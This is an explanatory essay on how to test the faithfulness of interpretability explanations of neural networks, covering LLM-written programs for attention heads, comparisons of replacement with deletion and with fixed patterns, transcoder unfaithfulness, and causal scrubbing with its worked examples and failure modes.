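*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) applied the test to attention heads in four language models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Llama-3B, and BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions. The models have 1,664 heads in total, and each head got its own program.

To write a program for an attention head, the researchers ran the model on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and recorded how much weight the head gave to each pair of tokens. They kept the largest 2.5 per cent of the weights and put a summary of them into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4 in most of the work, then wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a complete table of attention weights. The function can use the text and standard language-processing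 libraries, which can label grammatical relations, but not the network's activations.

Hayes and colleagues ran each function, compared its tables with the real ones, and showed the language model the examples the function had predicted best and worst. The language model then revised the function once, and whichever version did better on held-out stories became the head's program. Building the whole library took fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150 in fees.

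Many of the results are very simple. In GPT-2, a large share of the heads fit programs that do little more than this:

```
for each token i:
    weight[i][first token] = 1
    weight[i][every other token] = 0
```

### Scoring the fit

To measure how well a program's table Â matches the head's real table A, Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU):

```
IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)
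```

The sums run over all pairs of tokens, with i as the token doing the reading and j as the token it reads from. Here is the calculation for one invented row, which shows where a head attends from the last word of "The cat sat down", and for the first-token program above:

| | The | cat | sat | down | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
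| smaller of the two | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| larger of the two | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.30 |

Because every row adds up to 1, the score is IoU = (1 − d) / (1 + d), where d is the share of attention that the program puts in the wrong place. In this row, d is 0.30, so the score is 0.70 / 1.30, or 54 per cent.

The mean score was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B, so the programs misplaced roughly 18, 15 and 12 per cent of the attention. BERT's heads were harder to fit. For all four models, the programs did much better than baselines that spread attention evenly or put it on random tokens.

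These means use the highest-scoring program for each head, which Hayes and colleagues chose from all the programs that the language model wrote for any head in that network. In GPT-2, the best program had been written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases. In TinyLlama the figure was 99.9 per cent, or all but one of its 704 heads. An appendix, which gives somewhat lower means than the main text, reports an average for TinyLlama of 67 per cent with the best program and 28 per cent with the head's own.

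Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads, which is plausible, since many heads attend in similar ways. But it also means that the language model mostly failed to describe the heads it was shown, and the good scores come from matching heads to a stock of common patterns.

### Putting the programs into the network

To test the programs causally, Hayes and colleagues overwrote the heads' attention tables with the programs' tables while the model was running, starting with the best-fitting heads and working down. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent, or about 0.15 in average loss per token. They measured this on TinyStories, the same kind of text they had used to derive the programs.

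They also tried six multiple-choice benchmarks on science, everyday physics and common sense, which are unlike TinyStories. Accuracy did not fall significantly until they replaced more than 30 to 40 per cent of the heads. But each benchmark had only 200 questions, so sampling error can move an accuracy near 50 per cent by about seven points either way, which would make a modest loss hard to detect.

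Hayes and colleagues had sorted the library into six categories. As a control, they replaced each of the same heads with a random program from a category other than the head's own. With a quarter of Llama-3B's heads replaced this way, accuracy was close to chance on most of the benchmarks. It was 26 per cent on ARC-Easy, where most questions have four options, and 48 per cent on PIQA, where they have two. The categories overlapped more than intended, so some of these programs may have resembled the right ones. That would have made the control milder, so it can't explain the low accuracy.

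The test therefore detects programs that send attention to the wrong places. But passing is strong evidence that a program captures what the head does only if a wrong program would have clearly harmed the network's performance.

### Comparing replacement with deletion

Suppose that a head contributes nothing. Any program that also contributes nothing will pass. To rule this out, one has to delete the head without putting anything in its place, and count only the damage that the program prevents:

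```
share of damage prevented =
    (loss with head deleted − loss with program)
    / (loss with head deleted − loss of intact model)
```

A perfect program scores 1, and a program that is no better than an empty slot scores 0.

If deleting a set of heads does as little harm as replacing them, the numerator is close to zero, and the low damage from replacement is not evidence that the programs are faithful. Some models answered benchmark questions better with a small share of their heads replaced, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement may have worked like pruning, which removes heads outright.

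Programs that attend only to the first token are especially likely to pass for this reason. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a head can learn to attend to a token whose value vector, the content the head would copy from that token, is close to zero, which makes the head's output close to zero too. In language models this token, called an attention sink, is often the first one. A first-token program describes such a head correctly, but deleting the head would reproduce its output just as well. A wrong program may shift attention onto tokens with full-sized value vectors and do damage that deletion would not, so a first-token program can beat the wrong-category control without being any better than deletion.

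The same head can be idle on most tokens and affect the output on a few. Suppose "The" in the table above has a value vector of zero. Everything the head contributes then comes from the remaining 0.30 of its attention, which the first-token program leaves out. If the head had put 0.90 on "The", the program would have scored 82 per cent and still missed the head's whole contribution.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models and found that they could zero an average of 12 per cent of heads, choosing which ones separately for each input, while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within 1 per cent of the original. For the base Llama-3.2-3B model, the figure was about 8 per cent. Idle heads are therefore unlikely to account for all of the first quarter of heads that Hayes and colleagues replaced in that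 model, although the two studies allowed different amounts of damage.

Attention to the first token also doesn't prove that a head is idle. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the size of a head's output is a better indicator of idleness in most models. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similarly strong sinks can either improve or worsen performance.

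Deletion can also make a working head look idle. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2's name movers, other heads took over most of their function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes another mechanism, in which some later components always counteract an earlier component's signal in proportion to its strength. If a head adds 3 to the right answer's score and a later component subtracts 1 in response, deleting the head lowers the score by only 2. In four models judging whether statements were true, 52 of the 81 later components examined behaved this way. When deletion does little harm, the replacement test has little power to tell a good program from a bad one, whether the head is idle or the network is making up for its loss.

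Comparing a replacement with deletion can also expose a failure. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a transcoder to replace one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. A transcoder is a wider layer that learns to predict the original layer's output from the same input, with only a few units active at a time. Theirs had 32,768 units, with 32 active on any token. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each unit, and another used the description and the text to predict how active the unit should be.

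When Paulo and Belrose ran the model on these predictions, its loss rose about as much as when they set the layer's output to zero. The descriptions were too vague to rule out enough of the inactive units. Even a predictor that correctly ruled out 99 per cent of them would switch on more than 300 by mistake, and their predictor ruled out only about 80 per cent.

### Comparing replacement with a fixed pattern

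Even if a program works better than deleting the head, it might not need to read the text. When a head always attends mostly to nearby tokens, using its average attention pattern on every input may work well enough. Hayes and colleagues did not test this average as a control, but other researchers have tested fixed patterns on their own.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights in BERT and two related models with their average over many texts, so that they no longer depended on the input. They left the models' learned parameters unchanged and trained a small classifier on the activations for each of six tasks. When they did this to half the heads, performance fell little or not at all. When they did it to all of them, performance fell by 8 per cent on average, and by more in the better models.

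Their results also show that comparing a program with deletion can make the program look better than it is. On recognising names of people and places, one model scored 0.92 with its own attention, 0.89 with average attention patterns and 0.57 with all heads zeroed. The average patterns are a table of constants, yet they prevented about nine tenths of the damage from deletion, so a program could do the same without containing any rule about words.

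In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained next-token language models and fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads halfway through training. They chose heads whose attention varied little from text to text. By the end of training, perplexity was higher than with ordinary attention by 0.77 per cent in a 124-million-parameter model and 0.51 per cent in a one-billion-parameter model. With up to a quarter of the heads fixed, it made little difference whether the fixed pattern was the head's own average or a random preference for certain positions and distances.

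The rest of the model had half the training run to adapt, and a network that keeps training can learn to bypass whatever its designers install. So the figures are not comparable with the 16 per cent that Hayes and colleagues found without further training. They do show that a quarter of the heads can be replaced, with little damage, by patterns that ignore the text completely. For a program meant to track grammar or repeated names, the relevant number is how much more damage it prevents than the head's average pattern does.

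### The part that stays neural

The programs replace only the attention table A in a head's output `A x W_OV`, so they specify which positions the head reads from. The network still supplies x and `W_OV`, which determine what the head moves from those positions.

In the indirect-object circuit, the name movers, which raise a name's score, attend to the same name as the heads that lower that score. One attention program could fit both groups perfectly, and swapping it into either would do no damage. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30 to 40 per cent of heads. That is more than they tested, because the programs at best describe faithfully where those heads attend.

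A program can successfully replace an attention head even if the two arrive at the same attention pattern in different ways. The programs start from the raw text, but a head in a later layer starts from a residual stream that all the earlier layers have written to. A program might call a grammar library to find the verb and then attend to it, while the head might find the same word through its position or a list of common phrases. As long as the two patterns agree on the test sentences, the replacement doesn't harm the network's performance on them.

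### Same outputs from a different mechanism

Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, built a small example in which a replacement goes wrong in this way and the true mechanism is known. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short and explicitly preliminary note, starts with a network that computes the absolute value of each entry in a list:

```
y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)
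```

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one unit handles positive entries and the other handles negative ones. Olah then trained a transcoder to imitate this network, with a penalty for activating many units. When trained on random lists of mostly zeros, the transcoder learned almost exactly the same units.

Next, Olah made one list, with 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The original network processes this list like any other, using three active units. The transcoder learned a special unit that recognises the whole list and outputs the whole answer, which lowers the sparsity penalty because only one unit is active. Its ordinary units for those three entries shifted so that they stayed off when the special list appeared.

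A simplified version, with weights chosen by hand for illustration and only non-negative inputs, shows the consequences:

```
d  = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)
y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2/2 − x3/2) + d
y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1/2 − x3/2) + d
y3 = ReLU(x3 − x1/2 − x2/2) + d
```

| input | network's output | replacement's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
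| 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The replacement is exact on the repeated list and on every list with a single non-zero entry, but it fails on lists with two non-zero entries. It also contains a memorised answer that the network does not have. If nearly all the data are lists on which it is exact, swapping it in changes the network's output very little. It would also do far better than deletion or a constant output, so comparing it with those controls would not reveal either fault.

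Changing an input slightly can reveal the problem, as the fourth row shows. Lowering the first entry from 1 to 0.8 should change only the first output, but in the replacement it changes all three. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. When Olah penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, the memorising unit disappeared, although some ordinary units remained slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly in real models, where each neuron may serve several purposes and the Jacobian would include side effects of that sharing.

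Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the same property in language models. They scored how similar a transcoder's Jacobian is to that of the layer it replaces, where 1 means the two are the same up to scale and 0 means they are unrelated. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the similarity was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from transcoder units that had each copied a single neuron of the original layer. The remaining units alone scored about 0.05. These units also tended to change when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start, which would not happen if they were recovering fixed parts of the network's mechanism.

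Low similarity does not prove that the transcoder's units are wrong, given Olah's point about sharing, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how the units respond to larger interventions. They also found that when they kept only the most active of the layer's own neurons and applied a trained linear correction, the result reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did but preserved the model's predictions better.

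The risk grows when a replacement spans several layers. Some transcoders read from one layer and write directly to many later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network whose known mechanism has several steps. Such a transcoder can rewrite that mechanism as a sum of single-step shortcuts, which matches the network's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate steps.

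## Causal scrubbing

Hayes and colleagues replaced only one step of each head's computation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that covers every step of a program at once. Researchers use the program to work out which inputs the network should treat alike at each step. They then swap activations between those inputs throughout the network, without inserting any values from the program, and measure how much worse the network performs. For example, if a step depends only on whether a number is above 3, an activation computed from an 8 should work as well there as one computed from a 5.

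### The three parts of a hypothesis

To run the test, a researcher has to write down three things:

- a graph of the network that ends in the quantity to explain, usually the loss
- an interpretation graph, which is the program drawn with one node for each step
- a correspondence that assigns each step to a node of the network, so that wherever one step feeds another, the matching nodes are connected too

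Under the hypothesis, any part of the network without a matching step is irrelevant to the behaviour.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, that the correspondence records only which node goes with which step. It does not record which activation stands for "true". Causal scrubbing uses the program only to sort inputs into groups, so it does not need the translation functions that Palumbo and colleagues require.

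The researcher may redraw the network's graph in any way that leaves its result unchanged on every input in the dataset. This makes it possible to test a formula. Suppose someone thinks that f(x) describes what an MLP computes. They can rewrite the layer as

```
MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))
```

and propose that only f(x) matters. During the test, the error term in brackets comes from another input. Later layers still receive errors of the usual size, which they would not if f(x) simply replaced the MLP, but the errors no longer carry information about the current input.

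The same freedom permits empty explanations. If a network makes no mistakes on the dataset, its loss is zero on every input, so a graph that always returns zero is a valid rewrite. Chan and colleagues regard such rewrites as one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

### The algorithm on a small example

Redwood's own illustration is a network that reads three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and has to output "true" or "false". Three intermediate parts, A, B and C, feed a final part, D. The proposed program is:

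```
A' = z1 > 3
B' = z2 > 3
D' = A' or B'
```

C has no counterpart in the program, and neither does z3.

This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. The first replaces an activation with one that means the same thing under the program. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so when the network runs on the first input, A's activation may come from the second. D's activation may too, because `D'` is true for both inputs, but B's may not, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. In the second kind of swap, the replacement may come from any input. This applies to A's copies of z2 and z3, B's copies of z1 and z3, and everything in C.

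The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can in every run. It starts at the output and works backwards:

```
scrub(step, ref):
    if step is an input: return its value on ref
    other = a random input
    for each network part that feeds this step's part:
        if the part matches an earlier step of the program:
            new = a random input that gives the earlier step
                  the same value as ref does
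            value = scrub(earlier step, new)
        else:
            value = the part's activation on other
    return what this step's part computes from these values
```

Here is one possible run. The reference input is (5, 6, 7), whose correct label is "true".

| part | drawn input must match | in this respect | input drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5, 6, 7 | `D'` is true | 8, 0, 4 |
| A | 8, 0, 4 | `A'` is true | 4, 9, 1 |
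| B | 8, 0, 4 | `B'` is false | 7, 2, 5 |
| C | nothing | – | 1, 1, 9 |

A keeps only the 4 from its input and takes the other two numbers from a random input, say (0, 3, 6), so it runs on 4, 3, 6. B keeps only the 2 and might run on 9, 2, 0. The network then computes D from these activations, and the loss compares the result with the label of the original input. None of the parts received that input. If the program is right, A still signals "yes", B signals "no", and D gives "true".

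Suppose instead that A signals "yes" only if z1 is above 3 and z3 is below 5, while C covers the cases where z1 is above 3 and z3 is 5 or more. This network gives the same output as the program on every input, so comparing outputs could not reveal the difference. In the run above, though, A receives 6 as z3, so it doesn't signal. B doesn't signal because its number is 2, and C doesn't because its input is (1, 1, 9). D therefore outputs "false", and causal scrubbing reveals the difference as a rise in the loss.

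Causal scrubbing can't detect every difference of this kind, because it only groups inputs. Replacing `z1 > 3` with `z1 <= 3` produces the same two groups and therefore the same swaps, so a program that gets every answer backwards receives the same score as the correct one.

The method can also be slow, because every path from the input to the output gets its own input, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

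### Why the swaps use other inputs

When Redwood's researchers call a part of a network "irrelevant", they mean only that its activations carry no useful information about the current input. They therefore replace those activations with ones from a random input, rather than with zeros or averages. This removes only the information about the current input and keeps the activations' usual size and spread.

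The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* adds that zeroing a module's output can activate a backup. In its example, a network has learned to use a third module whenever the second outputs zero, so zeroing the second does little harm. If the second module's output is instead replaced with its activation on another input, the network keeps using that module, and performance drops.

Resampling has a drawback too. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), if two ways of removing a component's information do different amounts of damage, the loss of that information can't account for all the damage done by the more harmful one. An activation from another input also carries evidence about that input, which the network processes as if it described the current one. Scrubbing can therefore make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence, where a missing activation might only have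 lowered its confidence.

### The score

Redwood's researchers express the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

```
loss recovered =
    (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing)
    / (loss with shuffled labels − loss of intact network)
```

Shuffling the labels means scoring each of the network's answers against the correct answer to some other input. A score of 100 per cent means that scrubbing did not worsen the network's performance on average, and a score of 0 per cent means that the scrubbed network's answers matched the labels no better than if the labels had been shuffled. The score can fall outside this range.

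The trivial hypothesis that nothing matters allows every swap and scores 0, the bottom of the scale. The hypothesis that everything matters is also trivial, but it scores 100, the top of the scale, because each input forms its own group and no swap changes anything. A lookup table with one entry per input would therefore score 100. A high score is informative only if the program allows many swaps, and the score doesn't measure how many it allows.

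### A program for checking brackets

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. On randomly generated strings, it is right 99.99 per cent of the time. From earlier study of the network, the researchers believed that it runs roughly this program:

```
p[i]     = share of "(" among the brackets from position i to the end
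count    = (p[1] == 1/2) and (the first bracket is "(")
depth    = p[i] <= 1/2 at every position i
balanced = count and depth
```

A head in the first layer computes `p`, a running fraction read from the right, by spreading its attention over all the later brackets. `count` checks that the string has equally many opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. `depth` checks that the nesting depth, counted from the right, never becomes negative. The string "())(" passes `count` but fails `depth` because nothing closes its last opening bracket. Two later heads bring the result of `count` to the position where the network gives its answer, and a third brings the result of `depth`.

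The first hypothesis covered only those three heads. For each string, the two `count` heads received activations from strings with the same `count` result, and the `depth` head received activations from a string with the same `depth` result. Every other direct input to the answer came from a random string. The score was 93 per cent.

An earlier version of `count` left out the condition on the first bracket. The program gives the same answer for every string with or without this condition. A string such as ")(()" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but starts with a closing one, so the rest of it has too many opening ones and `depth` rejects it anyway. But without the condition the score was only 88 per cent, which is evidence that the network checks the first bracket separately.

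The researchers then added claims about how the heads get their information:

| hypothesis | loss | loss recovered | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| three heads carry `count` and `depth` | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| … and `count` comes from `p[1]` and the first bracket | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| … or `depth` comes from a separate check at each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
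| … or both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

A more specific program allows more swaps, which give an inaccuracy more chances to show. The claim about `depth` is especially vulnerable because it allows the head's input at each position to come from a different string, up to 40 in all, and a slight sign of imbalance in any one can make the network answer "unbalanced". The first version of this claim scored 77 per cent. Allowing for the first-layer head's slight attention to earlier brackets raised the score to 84 per cent. In the combined test, the losses from the two halves roughly add up.

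One of the researchers later pointed out in a comment that a loss of 1.22 is worse than that of a constant guess. In the test data, 26 per cent of the strings were balanced. A guesser who gave every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would have a loss of

```
−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.57
```

On the scale used for the scores, this constant guess recovers 87 per cent of the loss, more than the hypotheses that scored 84 and 72 per cent and nearly as much as the one that scored 88. It scores this high because the scale's zero point is the network's loss on shuffled labels, which is very large. The network is almost always certain of its answers, so shuffling the labels produces many confident mistakes, each of which adds heavily to the loss. The constant guess avoids these large penalties because it is never confident.

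The commenter still defended the explanation, because adjusting the scrubbed network's confidence would probably bring its loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support this. Answering "unbalanced" every time would be right for 74 per cent of the strings, and the scrubbed network was right for 82 per cent, so it had kept some of the information it needed, though far less than "72 per cent" suggests. Another commenter replied that others shouldn't be expected to care about a result worse than a constant guess without much more justification.

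### The induction rule under test

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) applies the method to the induction rule in a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers tested the rule on web text, at tokens where repeating an earlier pattern is especially likely to help.

To set the zero point here, they fed the two induction heads an unrelated text while the rest of the model received the right one, rather than shuffling the labels as they had for the bracket checker. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, and a hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that it recovers. This scale is much stricter. If shuffling the labels had given a loss of 5, say, a model whose induction heads were given the wrong text would still have scored 99 per cent on the bracket checker's scale.

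The rule makes a separate claim about each of the three things that an induction head reads. The query, which expresses what the head is looking for, should depend only on the current token. The keys, against which it compares the query, should depend only on the token before each position, as supplied by one head in the first layer. The values, which it copies, should depend only on the token at each position. The researchers replaced everything else with activations from the unrelated text:

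| what the researchers scrubbed | simple rule | averages added | last three tokens | refined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| values only | 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| keys only | 79% | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| queries only | 51% | 76% | 87% | 97% |
| all three | 35% | 62% | 76% | 86% |

The three-line rule recovers barely a third of what the induction heads contribute. Some researchers behind the original work on induction heads had guessed roughly this figure beforehand, so they evidently never considered the rule a complete account.

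Two refinements capture some of what the rule leaves out. First-layer heads tend to attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation predictably, and the induction heads use this change. Adding the average effect of such attention raised the score to 62 per cent. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, instead of one, raised it to 76 per cent. After "D" and "urs", two of the three tokens that make up "Dursley", a head can then attend to an earlier place where both occurred, and a match on two tokens is stronger evidence than a match on one.

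Finally, three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention patterns vary widely from text to text, but each copy supplies the same content, so the output is nearly the same as if they attended only to the current token. Treating them that way in the queries gave a score of 86 per cent. The researchers had reached 91 per cent by leaving these heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed, but they preferred the lower-scoring hypothesis because it explains more of the mechanism.

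Even the refined hypothesis falls short of a program. Each node of its interpretation graph passes on everything it receives, so the hypothesis specifies which information reaches the induction heads but not what they do with it. The test uses only unrestricted swaps, so the 86 per cent measures how complete the list of paths is. A program that specifies how a head combines three tokens into one query would have to pass a harder test.

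### Wrong programs that pass

In 2023 another group, using Redwood's software, tested causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. One graph adds four digits in the order ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. The group wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of adding the digits. All of them give the correct sum, but causal scrubbing distinguished between them. If a hypothesis assigns x1 + x2 to the node that really computes x0 + x1, the swaps bring in activations with the wrong x0 + x1, and the final sum is wrong. Exchanging x0 and x1 did not change the loss, as it should not, since x0 + x1 equals x1 + x0. The loss grew as the hypothesis got more of the order wrong.

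Other wrong programs also passed. A second graph takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x0 < 1/x1. The one-step program `x0 > x1` passes perfectly because it gives the same answers for these digits, but it doesn't for all numbers. If x0 is 2 and x1 is −1, the program returns "true" and the graph returns "false". The group advises writing more specific hypotheses, which often works. For example, a program that breaks mergesort into its steps would fail on a network that runs quicksort. But it doesn't help here. Two inputs have the same reciprocal exactly when they have the same value, so a program with separate steps for x0 and x1 allows the same swaps as one with steps for 1/x0 and 1/x1.

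A more serious failure involves a program that disagrees with the network even on the test data. The task is to add up three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1. The network gets every sum wrong by adding an extra 2, so its error is always 2. The wrong program adds the first three digits and ignores the last number, which means that the last number may come from any other input:

| true last number | swapped-in last number | error after scrubbing |
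|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average error is (2 + 2 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2. This is the same as before scrubbing, so the score is 100 per cent. Half of the answers have changed, but the smaller error in one case offsets the larger error in another. The group notes that this is more likely when a network performs poorly, because swaps then have room to improve its answers.

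The same group's second example of cancellation is less convincing. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, but the network always returns the first bit, and the wrong program returns the second. The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, which the group reports as full recovery. But shuffled labels also give 0.5, because the network does no better than chance, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

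Scrubbing can even make a network look better than it is. In an example from *Causal scrubbing*, a network is asked for the value of a bit that it cannot compute. On half of the questions, the easy ones, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On the hard half, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The network's best strategy is to guess on the easy questions and answer "I don't know" on the hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per question.

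The false program states that the network gives its usual guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. For each hard question, the algorithm draws an input on which the program gives the same output. Half the time it draws another hard question, and the network says "I don't know". The other half, it draws an easy question on which the network happens to guess the bit that is correct for the hard one, and earns 10 points. Hard questions now earn 5 points on average, easy ones earn 0.25, and the overall average rises to about 2.6. The score rises because the algorithm uses the correct answer to select inputs. An increase this large would make any researcher suspicious, but a smaller one could hide the drop in score caused by another mistake in the program.

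Something like this happened with the bracket checker. The researchers made their first `depth` hypothesis more specific by splitting the input to the `depth` head into several terms and drawing each from a different string. A more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy, but the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent. Mixing terms from different strings had diluted the stray hints of imbalance that had been causing errors. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

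Close substitutes for the right variable are also hard to catch. In random strings, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets nearly always gives the same result as checking for equal numbers and an opening bracket at the start. Without the 93 per cent for comparison, the researchers could not have told from the 88 per cent that a condition was missing. Every swap is also between inputs in the dataset, so the score describes the network only on that dataset. The bracket checker was trained partly on deliberately tricky strings, which it struggles with, but the researchers left these out of the test.

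We can also learn about such cases with methods that observe a network without intervening in it. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on bracket strings that fitted more than one rule. They found that these methods could predict how a network would behave on strings unlike its training data.

### Three ways to make the test stricter

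The simplest remedy is to look at the loss on each input before averaging. In the sum with the extra 2, a quarter of the errors fall from 2 to 0 and a quarter rise from 2 to 4, so the average absolute change is 1. A correct program would have produced no change. Redwood's researchers later began to look at losses this way too.

Another option is to compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the intact network's and ignore the labels. A reader of the appendix argued for this using the example of a network that computes sin(x). If every label is 0 and scrubbing changes the network's output to cos(x), the average squared error stays the same although almost every output has changed.

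*Causal Scrubbing* considers comparing outputs but prefers to compare the loss, because matching every output means explaining noise as well. A network may store two features in a single neuron, so that each slightly disturbs the other. If a program describes both features correctly and treats the disturbance as random error, scrubbing preserves the average loss but not the individual outputs. Comparing outputs would lower the program's score for leaving out the disturbance, which the paper considers unnecessary to explain.

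Critics replied that if the disturbance affects the output, a program without it is incomplete, and what looks like noise on one dataset could determine the answer on another. Whether the program can leave out the noise depends on its purpose. It can if it is meant to explain a good average score, but not if it is meant to predict what the network will do on a particular new input. Comparing outputs can also miss parts of the network's computation. One author replied with the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), whose output is matched perfectly by a program that computes only sin(x).

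The most ambitious remedy lets an adversary add distinctions to the hypothesis. A swap is then allowed only if it fits both the original hypothesis and the addition. If some addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the example with easy and hard questions, the adversary would add that the type of question matters. Hard questions could then be swapped only for other hard ones, which would remove the smuggled answers and bring the average back down from 2.6 to 0.25.

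The same adversary can't expose the program that ignores the last number. No matter how the adversary groups the inputs, within each group a 1 replaces a −1 exactly as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. An adversary who could choose which allowed swaps to make would succeed, because always inserting a 1 gives errors of 2 and 4, an average of 3. In the discussion of the 2023 results, researchers noticed that choosing the groups and choosing the swaps are different procedures, and that only picking the worst swap deals with cancellation.

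The authors describe adversarial checking as unfinished. They don't know how to combine two hypotheses that redraw the network in incompatible ways, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had worked on essentially the same problem, hadn't solved it either. The authors also suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They compare an interpretation to an argument that later arguments may overturn, unlike a proof, which a computer can check conclusively.

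### What a score of 35 or 86 per cent means

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he could interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he said of results like those for brackets and induction. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 per cent. An explanation that scores lower is partly correct, and he thought it could be either good enough for practical purposes or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling which of two mechanisms it is using.

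In a later review, Shlegeris concluded that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and that interpretability research was not going to produce one, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed important to him. He considered the negative results the main contribution of the work. These also included mediocre scores for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, and he said the negative results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability research within months. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers.

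A less pessimistic reply pointed out that explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. This shows that explanations can pass the test, but only for toy networks, so it doesn't contradict what Shlegeris said about larger models. When the method first appeared, another researcher had worried that it might be too strict about what counts as a real circuit.

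The results give that worry some basis. The test makes every permitted swap at once, so small inaccuracies accumulate, and three claims about induction that scored 90, 79 and 51 per cent separately scored only 35 per cent together. But anyone who offers the three claims as a single program is claiming that they all hold at once, so it is reasonable to test them together. The low combined score is good evidence that the simple induction rule is incomplete, but weak evidence that faithful explanations are out of reach, since the same researchers reached 86 per cent by adding a few more paths, in a model with only 16 heads.

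Percentages from different experiments aren't directly comparable, because their scales have different zero points. A constant guess scores 87 per cent on the bracket checker's scale, while a model whose induction heads read the wrong text scores zero on the induction scale. To judge how good an explanation is, a reader needs the raw losses, a simple guess for comparison, and a rough idea of how many swaps the program allowed.

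### Later use and a related approach

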